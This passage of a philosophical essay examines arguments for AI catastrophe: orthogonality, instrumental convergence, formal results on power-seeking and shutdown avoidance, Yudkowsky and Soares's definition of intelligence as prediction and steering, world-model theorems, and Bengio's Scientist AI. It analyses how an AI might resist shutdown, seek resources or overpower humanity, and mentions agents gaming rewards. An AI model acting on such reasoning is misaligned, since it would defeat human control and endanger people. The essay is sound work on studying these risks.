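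The companion thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off or gives it another job, and more still if it has extra computers and electricity. It could also have reason to harm people, because they might interfere and their bodies contain matter it could use. A modest goal is not necessarily safer. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish them and go on acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as rechecking didn't set back any other goal it had.

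Convergence has exceptions too. A sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock, because it has little further use for it. An agent that can't easily gather resources may not find more of them worth the effort, and one with powerful rivals faces strategic problems that Bostrom says nobody yet understands well. He therefore concludes only that we can't assume a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would leave human interests alone.

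### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the standard argument equivocates. They consider a shorter version with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

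They say that "intelligence" in the premise about superintelligence means *general intelligence*, the full range of human cognitive abilities. Bostrom's later book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest, and people can think about whether their goals are good. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to find it pointless and stop. But they find orthogonality plausible only for *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. If general intelligence includes the ability to revise bad goals, the argument has not shown that a superintelligence could keep a bad goal.

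The obvious way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Müller and Cannon reply that such a machine would not be dangerous enough. Chess programs already play far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. In the frightening stories, the program steps outside the *frame* of the game and starts to consider its power supply and its opponents' psychology. Müller and Cannon think that anything able to do this should also be able to ask whether chess matters. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is.

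Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved Go-playing program. Under the standard argument, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

But their example of the general doesn't quite support the point. She gives up a battle to win the war, which is a change of means, and the foot soldier could make the same kind of change on a smaller scale. To reflect on her final goal, she would have to ask whether the war was worth winning. A machine could become very good at considering more of the world as a possible means without adopting a new standard for judging ends. Müller and Cannon note that AIXI has no room for revising its reward, so it shows that a concept of intelligence can be entirely general about means while keeping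 ends fixed, although it doesn't prove anything about what real systems will be like.

### Would reflection change the goal?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which an intelligent machine might keep a bad goal: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence can do whatever people can, and the last because a machine's goal is whatever it acts towards. He leaves open how often the machine would reflect.

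His case rests on what happens when a machine considers changing its goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching nearly always loses. In one of Häggström's exceptions, a stronger machine offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first machine changes its goal, and threatens to destroy the first machine and every paperclip in sight if it refuses. The first machine agrees because switching leaves more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, therefore distinguish a strong thesis, that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak one, that each pairing is possible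 in some environment. The risk argument can rest on something close to the weak thesis, provided that those environments include ours.

Häggström responds to the claim that AlphaGo+++ can't have certain thoughts by distinguishing between considering a statement and concluding that it is true. The program can certainly consider "killing all humans has negative utility". If utility means victories at Go, the statement is false if the killing doesn't change the number of victories, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to believe it, as with other false statements. If utility means the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program may well agree with the statement and not care.

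Leonard Dung makes a similar point in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and still have no motive to follow them. People do seem to revise their final goals, which is a difficulty for this view. Dung suggests that humans' truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of, or that humans and machines differ in this respect. The suggestion about drives is not very convincing, since people have starved themselves for causes, but the the claim that machines might differ is enough to support the reply to Müller and Cannon.

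A more serious difficulty is explaining why a rational agent would keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it to. Once an agent gives up a goal, the goal is no longer its own, so giving it up doesn't mean failing to take the means to any goal the agent has. Häggström's argument therefore shows why a paperclip maximiser that deliberated about switching goals would decline, but not that an agent whose goals drifted would be making a mistake. This weakens the case for permanent goals, but it does little to support Müller and Cannon, who need goals to move towards human ethics, not just to change.

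Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, might supply the direction. Häggström concedes that his reply could fail if moral realism holds, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths, and if knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts it, but doesn't claim to have refuted it. Each part has respectable support. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards *moral internalism*, the view that a sincere moral judgement brings motivation with it.

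Dung thinks internalism gives no protection even if it is true. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone. An internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this only changes how we describe the machine and does not prevent the killing. Obeying moral truth might not save humanity either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximised, and a superintelligence that obeys it converts everything, including human brains, into a more efficient material for experiencing pleasure.

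These replies show that a highly intelligent machine could keep a terrible goal, but not that it probably would. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending orthogonality as a bare theoretical possibility and then reasoning as if it made hostile AI likely, an equivocation that Müller and Cannon don't discuss. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That is a reasonable objection to treating every goal as equally likely, though an account of how values evolved in organisms doesn't settle what engineers could build.

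Dung finds some evidence that ability and goals are separable in *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. Developers can train such systems to do well on almost any reward, including badly chosen ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points without playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward. If it couldn't, broad ability would come with some constraints on goals.

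The two sides disagree less than they appear to about whether instrumental intelligence is enough to make AI dangerous. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. Dung adds that an AI might overpower humanity by being better in a few strategically important fields, without being superintelligent. If so, a machine could be a threat without the ability to reflect on ethics, which belongs to general intelligence.

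### Does rationality lead to power-seeking?

Even if "intelligence" has one meaning throughout, the argument still needs the premise about power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides this premise into three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue those things. The strongest, which the risk argument requires, is that they will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

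Gallow objects to the same inference because a useful thing may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take time he values more and would probably fail. The reply that a superintelligence would face only tiny drawbacks assumes something about its desires, since a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. The orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave those desires open.

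Several philosophers study what rationality alone implies by supposing that an agent's goals are random and calculating what it would probably do. A small example shows why the result might be worrying. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. If every preference ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, the chance that the agent must stay on to get its favourite is two in three. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of two, the chance is 99%. Thorstad examines a much more general theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. Roughly, they showed that for most ways of reassigning rewards among outcomes, keeping more options open is better, and therefore avoiding shutdown is usually better.

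Thorstad thinks that this kind of counting proves too much. Imagine that engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a vast network of harmless states that the agent can never leave once it enters, each devoted to something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 9,900 states and the rest of the world offers 99, the calculation gives about a 99% chance that the agent will choose Dreamland. If that is right, engineers can easily prevent power-seeking by adding harmless states. Someone who objects that a clever agent would see Dreamland as one dull option is conceding that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will want.

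Thorstad also questions whether goals are random in any relevant sense. Swapping the values he places on helping an old lady across the street and on robbing her would make him a thief, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most rearrangements would make him a criminal. But this doesn't show that he could easily have become one, because that depends on how he acquired his values. For machines, it depends on their training, about which Thorstad is fairly optimistic. When he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. This is some evidence that language models won't interpret instructions absurdly literally, but weak evidence of how they would act, partly because of Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it.

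Gallow finds that an agent with random desires leans slightly towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no such lean towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. For example, stopping to build a better brain would delay an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more favourable to Bostrom. He represents an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with their probabilities. If position A offers every lottery that B offers and more, A gives more power. A rational agent with random preferences is then more likely to choose A than B, because it never does worse in A and some preferences make one of the extra lotteries the best. Survival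 fits this pattern, assuming a living agent could always do nothing and thereby bring about the same lottery as if it had died.

Most real choices don't fit, since each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that without further information about preferences, no ranking by power can cover every case and still predict what a random agent will prefer. His proof compares two abilities. With four possible outcomes, suppose an agent may either rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the others. Its expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on how easily it is pleased:

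| Agent's preferences | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that wants to avoid one outcome needs the power to prevent it, while an agent that wants one outcome needs the power to promote it, and neither ability is simply "more power" than the other. This difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because absolute power is at least as good as any other position whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict much more about an AI that has a real chance of near-total control than about one with many rivals, where seeking power carries risks and other drawbacks. He adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If each person in a group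 of friends would accept any pizza topping the others suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza. The same isn't true of agents that want different things and won't give way.

The mathematics thus supports a tendency to prefer power when gaining it requires little sacrifice, and a stronger tendency when near-total power is within reach. How much an actual machine would sacrifice for power, or make others sacrifice, depends on its goals and circumstances. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives a different reason for scepticism. It argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that two leading accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

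### The argument under three definitions

We can now apply the substitution test, putting one definition in place of "intelligence" throughout the four-line argument.

Under the predictive definition, the first line is a forecast that machines will predict a wide range of complex systems far better than people do. That is plausible, given how fast machine forecasters have caught up with the best human ones. Orthogonality also holds, since an engineer can attach the same predictor to almost any goal. But the premise about power fails, because a system that only predicts has no goal that power would help it achieve, and one with a goal may be very bad at planning. Tarsney's theorems don't cover systems without goals, because they assume that the agent values some outcomes more than others. But such systems may exist. Dung mentions the view that systems trained purely by *supervised learning*,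 which means learning from examples labeled with the right answers, can't have goals.

One can repair the argument by adding the premise that people will connect accurate predictors to goals, planning and the means to act. Tarsney thinks this is likely, because an AI that carries out complex plans can replace human labour. He notes that language models are not very agentic on their own, but that developers already build them into systems that take a user's objective, make a plan and carry it out.

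The self-sufficiency definition weakens the argument earlier, at its opening premise. The premise becomes that machinery will run, repair and reproduce itself without people, and do so better than human societies maintain themselves. Progress in reasoning is, again, weak evidence for that. Orthogonality becomes doubtful too, because machinery whose overriding goal was to dismantle its own power stations would soon stop being self-sufficient. The premise about power is false of an automated economy of simple controllers, which takes in ore and energy because of how it is built, without working out that they would be useful. Such an economy might still crowd people out, but showing this would require an argument about how machinery spreads. A defender of the classic argument would have to show that self-sufficient machinery is coming and that capable planners with dangerous goals will be running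 it.

Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation fails if we use Bostrom's own definition of intelligence throughout the argument. The opening premise then says that machines will far surpass people at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which doesn't require them to be wise about ends. Orthogonality is true with minor exceptions. But the premise about power is too strong. A machine could be superb at planning and have no final goal of its own, drawing up plans for whoever asked. One that did have a goal might decide that power was not worth the difficulty of getting it, or care too much about the people in its way. If we weaken the premise to say only that power is *often useful*, it is true, but the argument then shows only that disaster is possible, not how likely it is.

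A stronger conclusion needs premises about actual machines: that developers will build planners with lasting goals of their own, that training will leave some of those planners with goals that outweigh any concern for people, and that at least one will get a realistic chance at near-total power. None of these premises follows from skill at reasoning. In their later version of the argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include part of what these premises assert in their definition of intelligence, which covers steering as well as prediction.

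## Prediction and steering: the definition in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. In a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) notes that they avoid the term AGI because people disagree so much about what it means. They write instead about superintelligence, meaning a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Steering means choosing actions to bring about a particular state of the world.

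### Why good predictors agree and good steerers need not

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but all turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as an intelligence, whatever its parts. For example, the stock market does some predicting of short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish does some steering towards positions where its opponent's king is in checkmate.

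Predictors that start with the same information and keep improving will converge, because they are all checked against the same reality and a logarithmic score rewards them for matching it. Any competent model trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black, and never plaid. Skill at steering, however, doesn't determine the goal, so two opposing generals can be equally skilled while trying to bring about opposite results. Much of that skill is the same for every destination, which is why a driving instructor doesn't need to know where the pupil will eventually want to go.

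This is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Yudkowsky and Soares draw an engineering lesson from it. More data and computing power may fix a model's bad predictions without anyone having to find the mistakes, but making a model more capable doesn't correct it if it steers towards the wrong outcome. There is also no simple way to score the outcome a model steers towards, as there is for its forecasts.

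The convergence has limits, though, because it depends on somebody checking the predictions. Nobody can check what would have happened if an agent had taken the actions it rejected.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

To support the split between beliefs and destinations, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, and it has four conditions:

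- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences don't run in circles.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two lotteries doesn't change which of them it prefers.

An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and always took the lottery with the highest average utility. Suppose a train passenger likes a window seat best, an aisle seat next and standing least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed aisle seat and a lottery with a 70% chance of the window and a 30% chance of standing. If the window has utility 1 and standing has utility 0, the aisle must have utility 0.7. From these three numbers, we can predict every choice the passenger will make between lotteries over the three outcomes.

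Agents that break the conditions can lose out. A passenger who prefers a window seat to an aisle seat, an aisle seat to standing, and standing to a window seat will pay a penny for each swap and end up back at the start, three pence poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares use Aesop's fox, which leaps for some grapes, misses, and decides they were probably sour. If the fox later refuses to pay a rabbit a pittance to fetch the grapes, then either it wasted energy by jumping or it is now missing out. Its belief about how sweet the grapes were should not have depended on whether it could reach them.

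*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that any mind doing a nontrivial task very effectively is in some sense both predicting and steering, perhaps without knowing it. The book grants that no finite mind is perfectly efficient, and that real AI systems need not have separate modules for prediction and steering.

Even with those concessions, this goes further than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities as given and so can't show that an agent has beliefs of its own. Leonard Savage later derived both beliefs and utilities from an agent's choices, but his theorem doesn't require the beliefs to be true. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it may be possible to fit a utility function and a set of beliefs to an agent that acts entirely at random.

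The theorem also puts no restriction on what the utilities are about. Take a program that prints a rain forecast every morning and does nothing else. If we give utility 1 to every history of the world in which it prints what it actually prints, and 0 to all the others, the program maximises utility perfectly. A rock does too, if we give utility to lying still. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly mean more than this by steering. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they explain that a machine "wants" something, in their sense, if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. We have to look at how a machine behaves to find out whether it does that.

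### Does the definition contain the conclusion?

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the definition merges two separate capacities, understanding and acting, and so builds the book's conclusion into its premise. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. If intelligence includes steering, then any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition, and the danger is no longer a hypothesis about how certain machines would behave.

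The substitution test is easy to apply here because the definition has two separate parts, prediction and steering. Yudkowsky had done something similar before. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* quotes his account of a panel discussion at which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent. Yudkowsky asked whether that would include a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew off to Alpha Centauri. We would want to know what such a program was going to do, whatever we called it.

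Without the word "intelligence", the book's central argument is roughly this:

1. If companies use anything like current methods to build a machine that predicts and steers far better than people, it will steer towards a destination that has no place for people.
2. A machine that steers far better than people towards such a destination will get there, and everyone will die.
3. Therefore, if companies build such a machine with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

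The argument is valid, and neither premise is true by definition. Kraus doubts both. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to misfire much as evolution did when it gave humans a taste for ice cream that does little for their survival. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. Kraus also argues that a machine with bad goals might fail to defeat billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents. These disagreements are about engineering and power, and they remain under any definition of "intelligence".

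The reviewer's own counterexample also weakens the charge of tautology. The reviewer says that markets predict scarcity and steer resources, and that they have brought prosperity even though nobody fully understands or controls them. If markets meet the definition without killing everyone, the definition can't by itself imply that everyone dies.

The objection does identify a mistake readers could make. Besides the conditional claim in its title, the book forecasts that someone will build superintelligence. A reader who believes this because AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people has evidence for prediction but not for steering. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for steering separately. They think that training a machine to succeed also trains it to want things, in their behavioural sense. A chess program that learns to win will protect its queen, because losing the queen usually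 loses games. They add that companies are trying to build goal-directed agents because they expect to make money from them. These reasons could turn out to be wrong, so the book's case for steering does not rest on the definition alone.

In the Google Maps example, the app predicts travel times, but it also plans, because it compares routes and recommends a quick one. It doesn't control the car, and the user chooses the destination, so a system can evidently do part of the work of steering for somebody else.

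### Does good prediction need steering?

Yudkowsky and Soares expected someone to suggest building a superintelligence that only predicts. They reply that the work of making superhuman predictions involves steering. To predict the physical world, a system sometimes has to find new theories, which requires designing and running experiments. If it discovers halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets, it has to change its plan. Even deciding which thoughts to think, and in what order, requires some strategy. Reason's reviewer answers that this only means systems that can't act can't make certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but it still can't control the weather.

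Both sides treat choosing what to compute, choosing experiments and pursuing outcomes in the world as a single activity. All three involve choosing between options, but they affect very different things.

*Choosing what to compute* happens inside the machine. A weather model might divide the sky more finely around a developing storm, and a chess program examines some lines of play more deeply than others. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that algorithms that learn how to act can also learn which data to study and how long to compute, so agents will be better than passive systems at inference as well as action. That is plausible, but in this case the machine is steering its own calculation toward an accurate answer, and a weather model can do that without any preference about where the storm goes.

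*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) studies systems that choose in this way, predicting what each option would do and then picking one. The predictions can only draw on the information the system has been given, so more computation can't improve its picks beyond what that information supports. For example, if the evidence leaves a 70% chance that drug A is better than drug B, a system choosing between them in cases like this can be right at most 70% of the time.

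*Choosing experiments* raises the limit, because experiments add evidence. A trial of both drugs might turn the 70% into 95%. The machine could work out which trial would reduce its uncertainty most and print the answer, leaving people to decide whether to fund and run it. If the machine runs the trial itself, it needs money, equipment and permission, and it has to deal with any obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is strongest here, because a machine that can keep a research project going for months already has much of the skill it would need to pursue other ends, and stronger magnets are the sort of resource that Bostrom expected agents to seek.

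The argument for doom requires an AI to pursue outcomes in the world, which is easy to confuse with running experiments. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the best way to predict things is often to steer the world so that the predictions come true, and they give the example of a scientist who designs a new experiment. But an honest scientist runs an experiment to find out whether a prediction is true, not to make it true. A machine that improved its score by making its own forecasts come true would be far more dangerous than the scientist. It would also have to choose its outputs for their effects, and whether a predictor would do that is the point in dispute.

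So the reviewer is right that needing experiments doesn't give a predictor goals for the wider world. Keeping it passive could greatly limit its usefulness, because many of the most valuable predictions, such as how a new drug will act in the body, depend on somebody running experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares have good grounds for saying that superhuman prediction requires steering somewhere in the process, but they haven't shown that the predictor itself must do the steering.

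### Language models are no longer pure predictors

The reviewer also presents language models as a working example of prediction without steering. In the reviewer's view, the models have no goals and can't act, and when companies build agents from them, conventional, readable software sets the goals and makes the plans.

That picture fits GPT-2 and the first GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to match existing text, but developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to perform tasks as well. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a model may predict that a dirty joke most likely ends in a swear word, yet write a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing. In current agents, the trained network breaks a job into steps, chooses the next command, reads the result and revises the plan. The conventional software around it mainly runs the commands and passes back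 the results.

An AI can steer toward avoiding a swear word or finishing a programming job without having a goal that lasts from one conversation to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an AI trained purely to predict would end up caring about other things, but this is a further claim about what training produces.

But a model that only predicts can have much of the skill needed for steering. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a transcript in which a physics professor answers a student's question. To predict a novel answer reliably, a model must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. Similarly, a person with a model that accurately predicts a chess champion's moves can play like the champion by making the predicted moves. The person supplies the goal of winning, so the model doesn't need to have it.

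### Does steering need prediction?

People have disagreed for decades about whether a machine needs a model of the world to act well in it. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which people often summarise as saying that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it sensed.

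According to Richens and colleagues, the good regulator theorem proves much less than the summary suggests. Under its assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, and Conant and Ashby interpret this pattern as a model. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would therefore count as having a model.

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove something stronger. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. In each state the agent has at least two possible actions, and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The paper defines a *world model* as a set of estimates of these probabilities, each with a limited error. One can use these estimates to work out what would probably follow from any course of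 action.

The agent's goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal's *depth* is its number of sub-goals. A goal may offer alternatives, such as requiring a maintenance robot to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent receives each goal from outside and doesn't have to pursue it perfectly. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.25 has to succeed at least three-quarters as often, or 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

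Under these assumptions, an observer can recover each probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here are some values:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.068 |
| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.007 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.205 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Deeper goals require a more accurate model. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must have an accurate model if it maintains that performance on deep enough goals. But the standard allows large relative errors about rare events. In the last row, the permitted error is nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

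### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In the proof, we get information by making the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's push will open a sticky door. We have the robot push the door ten times and choose whether to aim for it to open at most r times or more than r times. Its first move commits it to one of these goals. Since it can't change the door's odds, it should choose whichever is more likely.

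Suppose the door opens 30% of the time. The chance that it opens at most twice in ten pushes is 38%, and the chance that it opens at most three times is 65%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most r" when r is 3 or more. An observer who knows nothing about the door but sees the robot switch at 3 can work out that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. The range narrows with more pushes.

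An imperfect agent's switching point can be only slightly wrong. If δ is 0.4, the robot can switch at 2, where the wrong choice reduces its chance of success by 38% compared with the right one, but not at 1, where the reduction would be 82%. The observer doesn't have to look inside the machine, so the method works even if a company keeps the details of its network secret.

It fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals it must reach with its next action, we can't use its choices to put useful bounds on the probabilities of what its actions will lead to. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but it makes the same choice whether the chances are 51% and 50% or 99% and 1%. Brooks's reactive machines could therefore do well at immediate goals without a model.

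Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model was still roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth the agents could handle, much as the theorem would imply. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the strictest form of the assumption, although the environment was tiny.

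The theorem shows that an agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, contains the information in a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The agent in the theorem also has no aims of its own and takes whatever goal it is given.

The agent also needs to know only how things respond to its actions, which is much less than it would need to forecast the future. The Reason review also argues that societies and markets are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict, and so would resist its attempts to steer them. Richens and colleagues would agree in part, because they say nothing guarantees that an agent will reach distant goals in a system whose behavior it can't feasibly learn. But even when a system can't be forecast years ahead, an agent may be able to learn the odds of each response to its actions.

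### Weaker assumptions and narrower agents

Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that flipped a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random.

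The extension to limited sight covers even an agent that can't tell any two states apart. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the test goals refer to the true state of the world and have no deadline. After its opening choice, the agent can wander at random until it has made all its attempts, perhaps without noticing. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slowness were penalized, as it usually is outside mathematics.

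In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires only that the agent do well on average, not on every goal. An agent that can observe only part of its environment bets on what it will observe after a series of actions. Even perfect betting at even odds reveals only whether a probability is above or below 50%, because 60% and 90% call for the same bet. To recover the probability, an examiner has to offer the same bet at different odds and see where the agent changes sides. Nayebi also proves that the agent needs a memory that distinguishes any histories calling for opposite, confident bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a related question about agents that see only their own past and so have to keep whatever they know of the world in memory.

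In Nayebi's account, what an agent must know depends on what its tasks test. No theorem can show that it must track distinctions that never affect its success. Even a perfect model of what each action would do doesn't generally determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the original assumption more directly, proving that it can't hold at every depth for agents that are less than optimal and choose each action from the current state and goal alone, without randomness. For any failure rate below 100%, such an agent does worse on some goal. Compounding errors illustrate how this can happen. A robot that does each step 99% as well as the best possible robot will do a job of 500 such steps less than 1% as well.

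Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that shops online has to get the login and the checkout right, but it may be badly wrong about pages it never needs. With the values in the first row of the table, their limit on the error for a transition that passes the test is 0.032 instead of 0.068. At a depth of 10,001, their limit is looser than the original because part of it doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge only where the examiner already knows that probability.

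These results mostly concern agents that can take on many different goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that is optimal for just one reward. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, the agent's policy carries exactly n log m bits of information about the real environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For an environment with 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. Fully describing this environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy supplies about a fortieth of a bit per probability.

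The standard paperclip maximiser has a single goal, so it could in principle steer perfectly in a familiar world while its policy revealed very little about that world. It might know much more than its policy reveals, especially if it had to work out the policy itself, but success at one goal wouldn't prove that it knew more.

Broad steering over many steps therefore requires prediction, at least in these simplified worlds. Without further assumptions, no similar theorem could show that accurate prediction requires steering, because a program that only prints rain forecasts can be as accurate as the weather's predictability allows.

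For Yudkowsky and Soares, this makes prediction the less important half of the definition. A machine that can steer far better than people towards a wide range of distant goals must already know a great deal about what its actions do. It still might not count as AGI under the predictive definition, because it only has to know what its goals require. A machine that ran a factory very well would need an accurate model of the factory, but it might be useless at forecasting an epidemic.

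## Scientist AI: a safety proposal that depends on prediction without goals

A program that only forecasts has no goal that power would help it achieve. This suggests that advanced AI could be made safe by building an excellent forecaster and keeping goals out of it. The most developed plan of this kind comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep neural networks helped make current AI possible. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a *Scientist AI* that would explain and predict events without trying to cause them.

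Bengio and his coauthors use "AGI" for AI with intelligence comparable to that of humans, and they treat intelligence and agency as separate properties that AI companies are pursuing together. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the industry uses the term for virtual employees able to do practically any job a person can. Bengio told the magazine that we do not need such agents to get the benefits of AI. A finished Scientist AI would be AGI under the predictive definition but not under the self-sufficiency definition. Whether it matched the industry's usage would depend on how many jobs consist of giving good answers.

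### The older argument about tools and agents

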